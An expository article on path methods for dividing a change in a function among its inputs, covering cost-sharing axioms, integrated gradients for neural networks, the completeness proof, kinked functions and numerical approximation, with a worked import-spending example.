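# Path methods for dividing a change in a function among its inputs, and their axioms

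## The problem of dividing a known change among the inputs that changed

Path methods divide a change in a calculated quantity among the inputs that changed. Suppose a company's spending on an imported material rises from one quarter to the next. The company has the formula for its spending and the value of every input in both quarters, but it may still want to know how much of the rise came from buying more, how much from the supplier's price and how much from the exchange rate. A path method moves the inputs gradually from their old values to their new ones along some route, and credits each input with the sum of the small effects of its own movement. The credits add up exactly to the total change.

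Different routes can give different credits, so much of the theory concerns axioms, here meaning requirements that a sensible division ought to meet, and how far a given list of them narrows the choice. One such axiom is that an input with no influence on the result gets no credit. Economists built most of this theory to share joint costs, and other researchers later applied it to business figures and neural networks.

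### The general form

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, state the problem as follows. Take a function $f$ of $n$ variables, with starting values $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ and final values $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. Find one number $z_i$ for each variable, the part of the change in $f$ due to the change in that variable, so that

$$z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n = f(s) - f(r).$$

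The number $z_i$ is the contribution of variable $i$ (also called its "attribution" or "cost share"), and the equation is the completeness condition. Completeness alone is a weak condition, since a rule that assigns the whole change to the first variable and zero to the rest satisfies it. The choice among rules therefore depends heavily on the axioms.

The function has to be deterministic and known, and the starting and final values have to be exact. Many everyday quantities meet these conditions. An advertiser's weekly spend is the number of clicks times the average cost per click. A basketball team's points come from games, minutes, attempts and shooting accuracy. An investor who asks why a portfolio did better than a benchmark can treat the benchmark as the starting point and the portfolio as the final one, so the two settings need not be two dates.

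This problem differs from regression because the formula and the numbers are given. A regression analyst has observations but no formula, so the analyst must estimate one and consider sampling error and whether the model fits. Here, two people who disagree about the contributions can only be disagreeing about how to divide the change.

The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a regression technique that economists often use to study wage gaps between men and women, has both difficulties. It splits the gap between two groups' average outcomes into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics translate into outcomes. To find the first part, the analyst fits a regression within one group, the reference, and estimates how much that group's average outcome would change if its members had the other group's characteristics. Either group can serve as the reference.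 Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, ran the calculation both ways on intensive-care records. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to this gap with women as the reference but took 0.7 points off it with men as the reference, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

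Noise may explain some of this disagreement. But Quintero and colleagues also show that such reversals can occur with a correctly specified model and plenty of data, so better estimation alone does not settle how to divide the change among the inputs.

A trained neural network counts as a known function here. Its weights were learned from data, but after training, anyone who has them can compute the output for any input.

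### Why derivatives at a single point do not add up

In the import example, which comes from Sun and Sundararajan, spending is $e = a \cdot p \cdot c$, where $a$ is the quantity bought, $p$ the price per unit in the foreign currency and $c$ the exchange rate. Between two quarters, $a$ goes from 4 to 5, $p$ from 1 to 12 and $c$ from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. If the manufacturing department determines how much the firm needs, the procurement department negotiates the price, and neither controls the exchange rate, management could use the three contributions to set the two departments' bonuses.

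Multiplying each input's partial derivative at the final values by the change in that input does not correctly divide the rise in spending. The partial derivative of spending with respect to quantity is the rate at which spending rises with quantity when price and exchange rate are held fixed. It equals $p \cdot c$, the cost of one more unit in local currency. At the final values this is 12 × 1.5 = 18, and quantity rose by 1, so this method attributes 18 to quantity. It attributes 7.5 × 11 = 82.5 to price and 60 × 0.5 = 30 to the exchange rate. The three figures add up to 130.5, but spending rose by 86.

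One might blame the choice of the final point. Derivatives at the starting values, or halfway between the two, give other totals:

| Variable | Start → final | Derivatives at the start | Derivatives at the midpoint | Derivatives at the final values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity $a$ | 4 → 5 | 1 | 8.125 | 18 |
| Price $p$ | 1 → 12 | 44 | 61.875 | 82.5 |
| Exchange rate $c$ | 1 → 1.5 | 2 | 14.625 | 30 |
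| Sum (true change: 86) | | 47 | 84.625 | 130.5 |

The midpoint gives a close but inexact result in this case. According to Sun and Sundararajan, no systematic way of choosing a single point works in general.

A linear function raises no such difficulty. If $f = b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_n x_n$, the partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $b_i$ at every point. Each variable therefore contributes $b_i (s_i - r_i)$, and these contributions sum to the total change. For example, if a firm's total cost is the sum of three unrelated bills, each bill contributes its own change to the change in the total.

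In the import example, by contrast, the effect of one variable depends on the levels of the others. Multiplying out the final spending, (4 + 1)(1 + 11)(1 + 0.5), gives the initial spending of 4 plus terms that add up to the change of 86. The terms that involve a single change are 1 for quantity, 44 for price and 2 for the exchange rate, which total 47. The terms that involve two changes are 11 for quantity and price, 0.5 for quantity and exchange rate, and 22 for price and exchange rate, which total 33.5. The last term, 5.5, involves all three changes. Using derivatives at the initial values counts only the 47. Using derivatives at the final values counts each two-change term twice, once under each variable, and the three-change term three times, which gives the mistaken total of 47 + 67 + 16.5 = 130.5.

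So 39 of the 86 arises from variables changing together, and we have to decide how to divide it among them. The choice hardly matters for very small changes. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains this for a product $xy$, whose change is $x\,\Delta y + y\,\Delta x + \Delta x\,\Delta y$. As the changes shrink, the cross term $\Delta x\,\Delta y$ vanishes faster than the other two, but it can be large for changes of ordinary size. The paper assigns half of the cross term to each factor.

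Interaction between the inputs makes the division ambiguous, while curvature alone does not. If $f = x^2 + y^3$, single-point derivatives again miss the total change, but $x$ clearly accounts for the change in $x^2$ and $y$ for the change in $y^3$.

Changing the variables one at a time secures completeness, but the result depends on the order. With two factors $x$ and $y$, the whole interaction effect is assigned to whichever factor changes second. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) sets out both versions and finds that they can give quite different components when the interaction is sizeable. One response is to average over all the orders. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), an economics paper on the growth of services, does this for six components of the change between 1995 and 2018 in each of 76 economies. The average no longer depends on an order, and it treats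 the components alike. It may not be the only good answer, because path methods also restore completeness, by keeping the partial derivatives but adding them up along a whole route from $r$ to $s$.

### From cost sharing to neural networks

The oldest version of the problem concerns bills that several people run up together. *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) traces its axiomatic study to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on cooperative games, in which players must divide a gain they produce together. In the usual cost-sharing model, each agent demands some quantity of a good, and the demands together generate a cost. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) sets out this model for goods that come in whole units. A cost-sharing method divides the cost using the demands and the entire cost function, including what smaller demands would have cost.

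The model has three restrictions that suit cost sharing. Demands start from zero, and zero demand costs nothing. More demand never lowers the cost. No agent's share can be negative, so nobody is paid for making a request. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proves directly that the additive methods in this setting (those that can divide a sum of two costs by dividing each cost separately and adding the shares) are sums of path methods.

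Sun and Sundararajan relaxed these restrictions in 2011, allowing any starting point and a function that can fall as well as rise. Contributions can then reasonably be negative. If the firm in the example had bought far more of the good at a slightly lower price, its spending would have gone up, and the price's contribution should be negative. They describe their problem as an almost trivial generalisation of cost sharing. That is true of the definition, but the cost-sharing theorems are harder to generalise because their proofs can rely on the restrictions.

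That became an active question after *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied the approach to neural networks. For a neural network, the final values are the input to explain, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the starting values are a neutral reference input called the baseline, such as an all-black image. The contributions then indicate which pixels moved the network's output away from its value at the baseline.

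People commonly interpret a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its variable to see how much each variable contributed to a prediction. For a network, the natural counterpart is to multiply the gradient (the list of partial derivatives) at the input by the input values, but this can fail even with one variable. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output changes by 1, but the derivative at the input is zero, so $x$ gets no credit. This is the opposite of the error in the import example, where using the derivatives at the final values gave credits that added up to more than the change.

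The 2017 paper also borrowed a theorem from cost sharing, which it treated as the same problem with the baseline fixed at zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, objected that a network's output can fall as an input rises, that the network need not be smooth, and that the inputs' contributions can be negative. They showed that the theorem does not carry over to networks unchanged, but does hold with an extra axiom.

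Both applications are still growing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several variants of the 2017 method that change its baseline, path or both, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds one whose paths follow causal relations among the inputs. In business analysis, *Holistic Cube Analysis* (2023) uses a path method to explain why a metric differs between two segments of a data set. In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study measures such as a success rate (successful requests divided by all requests). They consider it hard to divide the interaction effect in a non-arbitrary way, and regard this as the main difficulty.

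### Why subtracting two cost-sharing answers is a poor substitute

One possible approach to the two-point problem is to apply an existing cost-sharing method twice. The first application divides the final value $f(s)$ among the variables as if they had all started from zero, and the second divides the starting value $f(r)$ in the same way. Each variable's share of the change is its first share minus its second. These differences sum to $f(s) - f(r)$, so completeness holds.

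In the import example, spending is zero if quantity, price or exchange rate is zero, so the three are equally indispensable when spending is measured from zero. The best-known cost-sharing methods, Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik, therefore split a product equally, giving each variable 30 of the final 90 and 1⅓ of the initial 4. Subtracting the initial shares from the final ones gives every variable 28⅔, although the price rose twelvefold and the quantity by a quarter. If the quantity had stayed at 4, spending would have risen from 4 to 72, and this procedure would still attribute a third of the rise to the quantity.

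The reason, as Sun and Sundararajan explain, is that the subtraction follows a path from $r$ down to zero and then from zero up to $s$, so the function's behavior between $r$ and $s may hardly affect the result. For many variables, the zero point also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Let $f$ be the number of days times the temperature in degrees Celsius, a crude index of how much ice melts, and let the days go from 1 to 2 and the temperature from 10 to 20 °C. The index rises from 10 to 40, and subtraction by the Aumann-Shapley formula attributes 15 of the 30-point increase to temperature. If the same index is rewritten in terms of degrees Fahrenheit, temperature's share becomes about 23.9, because the path now passes through 0 °F, which is much colder than 0 °C.

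Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reduce the two-point problem to cost sharing more carefully. They first re-measure every variable so that its starting value becomes zero, which removes the detour. They then add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, divide that sum among the variables, and subtract the linear function's shares. This works only for methods whose results don't depend on units or zero points, and whose shares for a sum of functions equal the sum of the shares for each function. Lundstrom and colleagues found that even some methods with both properties give negative shares in ordinary cost-sharing problems, so the two sets of shares need not be valid cost-sharing solutions.

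## Path methods and why their contributions sum to the total change

### From small steps to an integral

A path method's result depends on the function only along a route from $r$ to $s$, so there is no detour through zero. The easiest routes to follow change one variable at a time. In the import example, suppose the quantity rises first, from 4 to 5, while the price and the exchange rate are still 1. This adds 1 to spending. The price then rises from 1 to 12 with the quantity at 5, which adds 55, and the exchange rate rises last and adds 30. These credits sum to 86, the total change in spending, because each step starts at the level of spending where the previous one ended.

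In the reverse order, the contributions are 2 for the exchange rate, 66 for the price and 18 for the quantity. These also sum to 86, but the quantity's contribution is now eighteen times as large, because an extra unit costs 18 instead of 1 by the time the quantity rises.

The variables can also take turns. Divide each variable's change into equal parts, and in each round move the quantity by one part, then the price, then the exchange rate:

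| Rounds | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| 2 | 4.56 | 59.13 | 22.31 |
| 10 | 7.74 | 61.77 | 16.49 |
| 100 | 8.50 | 62.28 | 15.22 |
| Limit | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

Every row sums to 86, apart from rounding. As the number of rounds grows, the order within a round matters less, and the credits approach limits. Sun and Sundararajan describe any path this way, as the limit of routes that change one variable at a time. A variable's contribution is then the total effect of infinitely many tiny changes in that variable alone.

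To write the limit as a formula, let $\gamma(t)$ be the values of all the variables at time $t$, with $\gamma(0) = r$ and $\gamma(1) = s$. During a short interval $dt$, variable $i$ moves by $\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$. This movement changes the function by about $\partial_i f(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$, where $\partial_i f$ is the partial derivative with respect to variable $i$. Adding up these effects gives the single-path method:

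$$z_i = \int_0^1 \partial_i f(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

When the variables take turns in ever smaller parts, the route approaches the straight line $\gamma(t) = r + t(s - r)$. In the import example the quantity is then $4 + t$, the price $1 + 11t$ and the exchange rate $1 + 0.5t$. The quantity's contribution is

$$\int_0^1 (1 + 11t)(1 + 0.5t)\,dt = 1 + 5.75 + 1.83\ldots = 8.58\ldots$$

The cost of an extra unit rises from 1 to 18 along this line and averages 8.58. On any straight-line path, a variable's contribution is its change times the average of its partial derivative along the path. The failed calculations used the derivative at a single point instead of this average.

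The formula works only if the intermediate settings make sense. Half a unit of material does, but *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on banks' forecasts, points out that two runs may contain different loans or use different model code. In that case, there may be no valid state halfway between them.

### One route for every pair of endpoints

A path connects one starting point to one end point, but a method has to work for any pair of endpoints, so it needs a family of paths, one for each pair. Once someone has chosen the family, the integral gives exactly one set of contributions for each function and pair of endpoints.

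The routes for different pairs of endpoints can have different shapes. Sun and Sundararajan call a family of routes affine if it takes one route across the unit cube, from $(0, \dots, 0)$ to $(1, \dots, 1)$, and stretches it to fit each pair. Their general definition requires every route to be monotone. Without this condition, the integral still makes sense, but a variable can get a negative contribution even when the function never falls as the variables move towards their final values.

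The speed of travel along the route does not affect the contributions. If $t = \varphi(u)$ is a new schedule for the same route, each variable's velocity is multiplied by $\varphi'(u)$, and changing the variable of integration gives back the original integral. Slower travel through a stretch makes the effects per unit of time smaller, but they add up over a longer time. Changing how fast the variables move relative to one another gives a different route with different contributions, as when the price does most of its rising before the quantity has moved much.

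Sun and Sundararajan's definition of a path method also covers averages of single-path methods, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Lundstrom and colleagues allow a probability distribution over infinitely many routes. Averaging can give methods that no single monotone route matches. Suppose two variables both go from 0 to 1, and we give equal weight to the two orders of changing them one at a time. The first order passes through $(1, 0)$ and the second through $(0, 1)$, so the averaged contributions depend on the function's value at both points. Any monotone route misses at least one of these points, and we could change the function near that point without affecting the route's contributions, but the averaged contributions would change.

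### The straight-line, one-at-a-time and serial families

The abstract of Friedman's 2004 paper lists three common cost-sharing methods that paths generate.

The Aumann-Shapley method uses the straight path from the starting inputs to the final ones, so every variable has completed the same fraction of its change at any point along the path. When applied to neural networks, the method is called integrated gradients.

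The Shapley-Shubik method switches the $n$ variables one at a time from their starting to their final values and averages each variable's contribution over all $n!$ orders. Only one variable changes at each step, so the integral along that part of the path is the difference between two values of $f$, and the method needs no derivatives. A random order method uses the same paths with any fixed weights on the orders.

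The serial method moves all the variables at equal speed, and each one stops when it reaches its final value. In the import example, all three first rise by 0.5, and the exchange rate reaches its final value. The quantity and the price then rise by another 0.5, and the quantity stops. After that, only the price rises, by its remaining 10.

| Method | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
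| Order: quantity, price, exchange rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| Order: exchange rate, price, quantity | 18 | 66 | 2 |
| Shapley-Shubik (average of six orders) | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |
| Aumann-Shapley (straight line) | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |
| Serial | 2.10 | 81.23 | 2.67 |

The Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley rows agree because spending is a product of distinct variables; for other functions the two methods can differ.

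The serial figures are hard to defend here because "equal speed" depends on comparing units of material with units of currency. If the firm quoted the price in hundreds of the foreign currency, the price would go from 0.01 to 0.12 and reach its final value first, and its contribution would fall from 81.23 to about 47.07. The method makes more sense when all the variables are amounts of the same thing, such as several users' demands for water from a shared supply.

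Sun and Sundararajan also link the other two methods. The Shapley-Shubik contributions are averages over random walks from $r$ to $s$ along the edges of a box, where each edge changes one variable completely. If the box is divided into a grid of smaller boxes, a random walk along their edges tends to stay near the diagonal. Under some regularity conditions on the function, the average contributions therefore approach those of the straight-line method as the grid becomes finer.

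The function $x^2y$ shows this as $x$ and $y$ both go from 0 to 1. With one step per variable, there are two orders, and the average contribution of $x$ is ½. With two half-steps per variable, there are six equally likely orders, and the average is about 0.58. With ten steps per variable, the average is 0.65. The contribution of $x$ along the straight-line path is ⅔.

### The proof of completeness

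Suppose that $f$ has continuous partial derivatives and that the path is smooth. As the variables travel along the path, the value of the function is $f(\gamma(t))$, which depends on $t$ alone. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum of the effects of the separate variables:

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t)) = \sum_{i=1}^n \partial_i f(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t).$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the right, each term becomes one variable's contribution. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the total change. Therefore

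$$z_1 + \dots + z_n = f(\gamma(1)) - f(\gamma(0)) = f(s) - f(r).$$

This is the gradient theorem for line integrals. The argument holds for any path the variables take, so every single-path method satisfies completeness.

If a route has corners, such as one that switches one variable at a time, we apply the theorem to each smooth piece and add the results. The function's value at each corner appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only $f(s) - f(r)$ remains. Averaging the contributions over routes gives the same total, because every route gives that total and the weights sum to 1.

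### Functions with kinks

Many neural networks lack continuous partial derivatives. One common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns a number $z$ into $\max(0, z)$, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Other layers take the maximum of several numbers, which creates kinks wherever the largest two are tied.

Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of zero length, area or volume. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this condition is too weak. Their first counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a function of one variable that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. It equals ½ on the middle third of the interval, ¼ and ¾ on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so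 on. These flat stretches have a total length of 1, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the integral gives $x$ a contribution of 0, even though the function rises by 1.

A finite network of ordinary layers will not produce Cantor's staircase, but their second example, $\max(x, y)$, is a common operation. It is continuous everywhere and differentiable except on the line $x = y$, which has zero area. At a point on that line, a small increase in $x$ raises the maximum at rate 1 and a small decrease leaves it unchanged, so the partial derivative with respect to $x$ does not exist. The straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ lies entirely on the line, so the integral along it is undefined.

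Such ties can easily arise by accident. Two equal pixels in a photograph stay equal all the way from an all-black baseline, so a layer that takes their maximum stays at its kink. The serial family is especially prone to ties, since variables that start out equal remain equal until one of them stops.

A program will still return numbers in such a case, but they can depend on how the programmer wrote the function. Suppose $\max(x, y)$ is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) + y$. With the common convention that the slope of ReLU at zero is 0, the straight line gives the whole change to $y$. If the function is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x) + x$ instead, the whole change goes to $x$. The contributions sum to the correct total of 1 in both cases.

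Lerma and Lucas repair the theorem by adding two conditions. The function must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant $K$ the output never changes by more than $K$ times the distance the input moves. This excludes Cantor's staircase, which becomes arbitrarily steep. The function must also be differentiable at $\gamma(t)$ for almost every $t$ along the path used, which excludes $\max(x, y)$ along the diagonal $x = y$. The first condition does not guarantee the second. Rademacher's theorem says that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere in the whole space, but the points where it is not differentiable can include an entire path.

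The proof follows the smooth case closely. A smooth path has bounded speed, so $f(\gamma(t))$ is a Lipschitz function of $t$. The fundamental theorem of calculus holds for Lipschitz functions even if they have kinks. By the second condition, the chain rule holds at almost every $t$, and the points where it fails do not affect the integral.

Completeness is one matter, and whether the contributions at a kinked function are the natural ones is another. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, approached the second by smoothing the network. They replace every ReLU with a softplus function,

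$$s_\alpha(z) = \frac{\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha},$$

which has no kink. The difference between the two is greatest at $z = 0$, where it is about $0.69/\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ gives a closer fit. As $\alpha$ grows, the smoothed network $F_\alpha$ approaches the original $F$ uniformly over the whole input range.

That is not enough by itself, because path methods use slopes, and two functions can have almost equal values but very different slopes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore prove that there is an open set $U$, containing all of the input range except a part of zero volume, on which the gradients of the smoothed function $F_\alpha$ also approach the gradient of $F$. If almost all of the straight line from $r$ to $s$ lies in $U$, the straight-line contributions for $F_\alpha$ approach those for $F$.

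Without the condition on the line, the contributions can depend on how the function is written. For $\max(x, y)$ along its diagonal, smoothing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) + y$ gives ½ to each variable for every $\alpha$. But applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so we can also write the function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)) + y$. Smoothing both ReLUs gives ⅓ to $x$ and ⅔ to $y$ for every $\alpha$. Off the diagonal, the redundant ReLU makes no difference in the limit.

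### How contributions respond to small changes in the final values

A kink can also cause trouble when the path does not run along it. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function $|x - y|$ with starting values $(0, 0)$. If the final values are $(1, 1.01)$, the function equals $y - x$ along the whole straight line, so $x$ contributes −1 and $y$ contributes 1.01. If the final values are $(1, 0.99)$ instead, $x$ contributes 1 and $y$ contributes −0.99. The function ends at 0.01 in both cases, but both contributions change sign. Each contribution changes by just as much however close the two final points are, provided that they lie on opposite sides of the kink.

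For smoother functions they prove that this cannot happen. Suppose that the gradient of $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, that $|\partial_i f|$ is never greater than $M$, and that variable $i$ ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$. With fixed starting values, moving the final values by a distance $d$ then changes variable $i$'s straight-line contribution by at most

$$\left(M + \frac{|b_i - a_i|}{2}\,L\right) d.$$

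The first term arises because moving the endpoint alters the total change in variable $i$, and each unit of that change contributes at most $M$. The second arises because the move also shifts the line, so the derivatives are evaluated at slightly different points. A point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line shifts by $t$ times $d$, and the average of $t$ is ½, so the second term has a factor of ½.

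Products and other polynomials on a bounded range satisfy these conditions, and so do softplus networks. Smoothing a ReLU network only partly solves the problem, though. The slope of $s_\alpha$ changes at a maximum rate of $\alpha/4$, so as $\alpha$ grows and the smoothed network approaches the original, $L$ can grow without limit and the guarantee becomes useless. A user explaining a single prediction near a kink should therefore treat the contributions with caution, even if they sum exactly to the change.

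### Computing the integral

For a product, the integral takes a few lines of algebra. For most networks, nobody has a usable formula for it, so programs estimate it from the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the straight line into $m$ equal steps, compute the gradient at the end of each step, and average the results. They then multiply each variable's average partial derivative by the change in that variable.

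With $m = 1$, this is the calculation from derivatives at the final values, which gave 130.5 in the import example. More steps bring the total closer to 86, and better rules do so much faster:

| Rule | Gradient evaluations | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of steps | 10 | 9.44 | 64.27 | 16.49 | 90.20 |
| Ends of steps | 20 | 9.01 | 63.30 | 15.79 | 88.09 |
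| Trapezoidal | 11 | 8.59 | 62.34 | 15.09 | 86.03 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 2 | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86.00 |

The first rule uses the far end of each step, where the derivatives in this example are larger, so it overshoots. Its error roughly halves when the number of steps doubles. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports the same pattern for its method on synthetic data. The trapezoidal rule averages the two ends of each step, which cancels most of this error.

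A Gauss-Legendre rule with $m$ points integrates polynomials exactly up to degree $2m - 1$, the highest degree possible, by using unequally spaced points and suitable weights. The derivatives of a product of three variables are quadratic along a straight line, so two points are enough to integrate them exactly. *A Scalable Nonparametric Continuous-Time Survival Model through Numerical Quadrature* (2026) notes that these rules can also converge much faster than equally spaced ones for other very smooth functions. A ReLU network's gradient jumps along the path, so faster convergence is not guaranteed for it.

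Completeness makes the estimated contributions easy to check, since their sum should equal $f(s) - f(r)$, which takes only two evaluations of $f$ to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, and advised users to check the sum and add steps if it was off. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

If the estimated contributions don't sum to the total change, at least one of them is wrong. They can also be wrong when the sum is correct, because errors of opposite sign can cancel. For example, take $f = x^2 - y^2$, with both variables going from 0 to 1. The true contributions are 1 and −1. Estimating them from a single gradient at the final values gives 2 and −2, which sum to the correct total of zero even though each is twice the true value.

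Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters in practice. A network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant between neighboring kinks on the line from $r$ to $s$. Their algorithm finds these kinks layer by layer, then computes the integral exactly using one gradient for each stretch between them. This often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

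They then took three networks trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, and used a black baseline for every test image. For each image, they used enough equal steps for the contributions to sum to approximately the right total, as the 2017 advice recommends. The resulting contributions had an average relative error of 25–45% compared with the exact values. The trapezoidal rule was considerably more accurate with fewer samples. We can't infer the typical error for today's much larger models from three small image networks, but the sum can look right while the individual contributions are far off.

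Several recent papers therefore test the individual contributions as well. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) compares Gauss-Legendre results from 16 and 32 points, then uses 64 or 128 if necessary. It accepts a result when doubling the number of points changes the contributions, added up without regard to sign, by no more than about 0.1%. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides an image network's output among pathways through the network, uses a 512-step calculation as its reference. The sum was within 1% of the true change at every number of steps tested, starting from 8. The paper uses 64 steps, at which the highest-ranked pathways also largely matched those in the reference for the vast majority of images.

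The number of steps needed varies widely between models. In one case in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's atmosphere, four steps recovered 99.42% of a shift in predicted temperature, but results varied enough that the paper suggests eight. Language models tend to need far more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps and chose 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference calculations and 2,048 for the other five.

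Placing the steps better can reduce the number needed. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) uses about 1% of the images to estimate where along the line the gradient changes fastest, then uses that estimate to choose the sampling points for the rest. The speed of travel along the path can therefore affect an approximation, though not the exact integral, because changing how the speed varies changes where equal time steps fall.

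Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, change the network instead. They replace each ReLU with a quadratic function, $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned in training, and remove other non-polynomial operations. Each block then at most doubles the degree, so a network with $L$ blocks is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$, and $2^{L-1}$ Gauss-Legendre points compute the straight-line contributions exactly, up to rounding. Three blocks therefore require four gradient evaluations. They report that the predictions remain competitive with those of ordinary networks of the same kind. They keep the number of blocks moderate because each added block doubles the number of points, and repeated squaring can make the intermediate values very large.

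## Linearity, the two sensitivity axioms and the sign axioms

Completeness alone excludes few rules, so economists and computer scientists add further axioms that path methods with monotone paths satisfy but many other rules do not. The proofs are short and assume that the same family of paths is used for every function.

### Linearity and additivity

A method is additive if, for any functions $f$ and $g$ with the same starting and final values,

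$$z_i(f + g) = z_i(f) + z_i(g).$$

A method is linear if $z_i(af + bg) = a\,z_i(f) + b\,z_i(g)$ for all real numbers $a$ and $b$. Path methods are linear because they integrate partial derivatives along a route, and both differentiation and integration are linear. Averages over several routes with fixed weights are also linear. A method whose route depends on the function may not be linear.

One simple repair of the failed single-point calculations is to find how much each variable would change the function if it alone changed, then scale these effects to sum to the total. In the import example the separate effects are 1, 44 and 2, and scaling them to 86 gives about 1.83, 80.51 and 3.66. This rule is not additive. Suppose a firm pays two bills, $xy$ and $x$, and both variables go from 1 to 2. If an accountant divides the bills separately, $y$'s contribution is 1.5 from the first and 0 from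 the second. If the accountant merges them into $xy + x$, $y$'s contribution falls to about 1.33, even though $y$ does not affect the added bill.

Sun and Sundararajan give two reasons for additivity. The first is that if a system consists of independent sub-processes whose results add up, we should be able to divide the change in each one separately. The second is simplicity, since dividing a change means giving a linear account of it, and an additive method keeps any linear structure the function already has. Lundstrom and colleagues mention models that take a weighted vote among several neural networks. Under linearity, each input's contribution to such a model is the average of its contributions to the individual networks, weighted as in the vote.

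The sub-process argument works well for two bills, but the axiom covers every way of writing a function as a sum. For example,

$$xy = \tfrac14 (x + y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x - y)^2.$$

Neither square is a bill that anyone pays, yet a linear method must divide $xy$ consistently with its division of the two squares. The simplicity argument does cover this case, but it shows only that additive methods are convenient, not that a non-additive division is unfair or misleading. Additivity also doesn't determine how to divide the interaction in $xy$ itself.

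Additivity is slightly weaker than linearity. It implies that $3f$ gets three times the contributions of $f$, because $3f = f + f + f$, and a similar argument covers fractions. Additivity alone does not cover irrational multiples such as $\sqrt2$. Sun and Sundararajan cover these for multilinear functions by adding a sign axiom. Under this axiom, if a function never falls as a variable rises, then a variable that rises cannot get a negative contribution. Its contribution to $cf$ therefore cannot fall as $c$ grows, so its contribution to $\sqrt2 f$ must lie between 1.41 and 1.42 times its contribution to $f$. The same holds for any closer pair of fractions on either side of $\sqrt2$, so the multiple must be exactly $\sqrt2$. The argument extends to any function with bounded partial derivatives, because adding a large enough multiple of $x_i$ makes the function rise with $x_i$.

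### The dummy axiom and its rival

If $f$ does not depend on $x_i$, the dummy axiom requires $z_i = 0$. Path methods satisfy this axiom because $\partial_i f$ is zero everywhere, so its integral along any path is zero. Computer scientists often call the axiom sensitivity(b).

In cost sharing, the dummy axiom means that people should not pay for costs they do not cause. Moulin and Vohra give two familiar methods that violate it. One divides every bill in fixed proportions, and the other in proportion to the amounts demanded. Both are additive and complete. Suppose two users each ask for one unit, and serving the first costs 10 while serving the second costs nothing. The dummy axiom requires them to pay 10 and 0, but under the method proportional to demand they pay 5 each.

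The proportional answer follows from a rival principle, that equal demands should be charged equally whatever they cost to meet. Moulin and Vohra point out that both principles are in common use. Post offices charge the same for rural and urban mail although the costs differ, but they charge more for international mail. The two principles are incompatible, so adopting the dummy axiom is a choice about fairness. The choice is easier for the import example than for the post office, because a quantity of material and an exchange rate have no common unit in which their changes could be equal. The rival principle is a real option when the inputs are several departments' use of one server.

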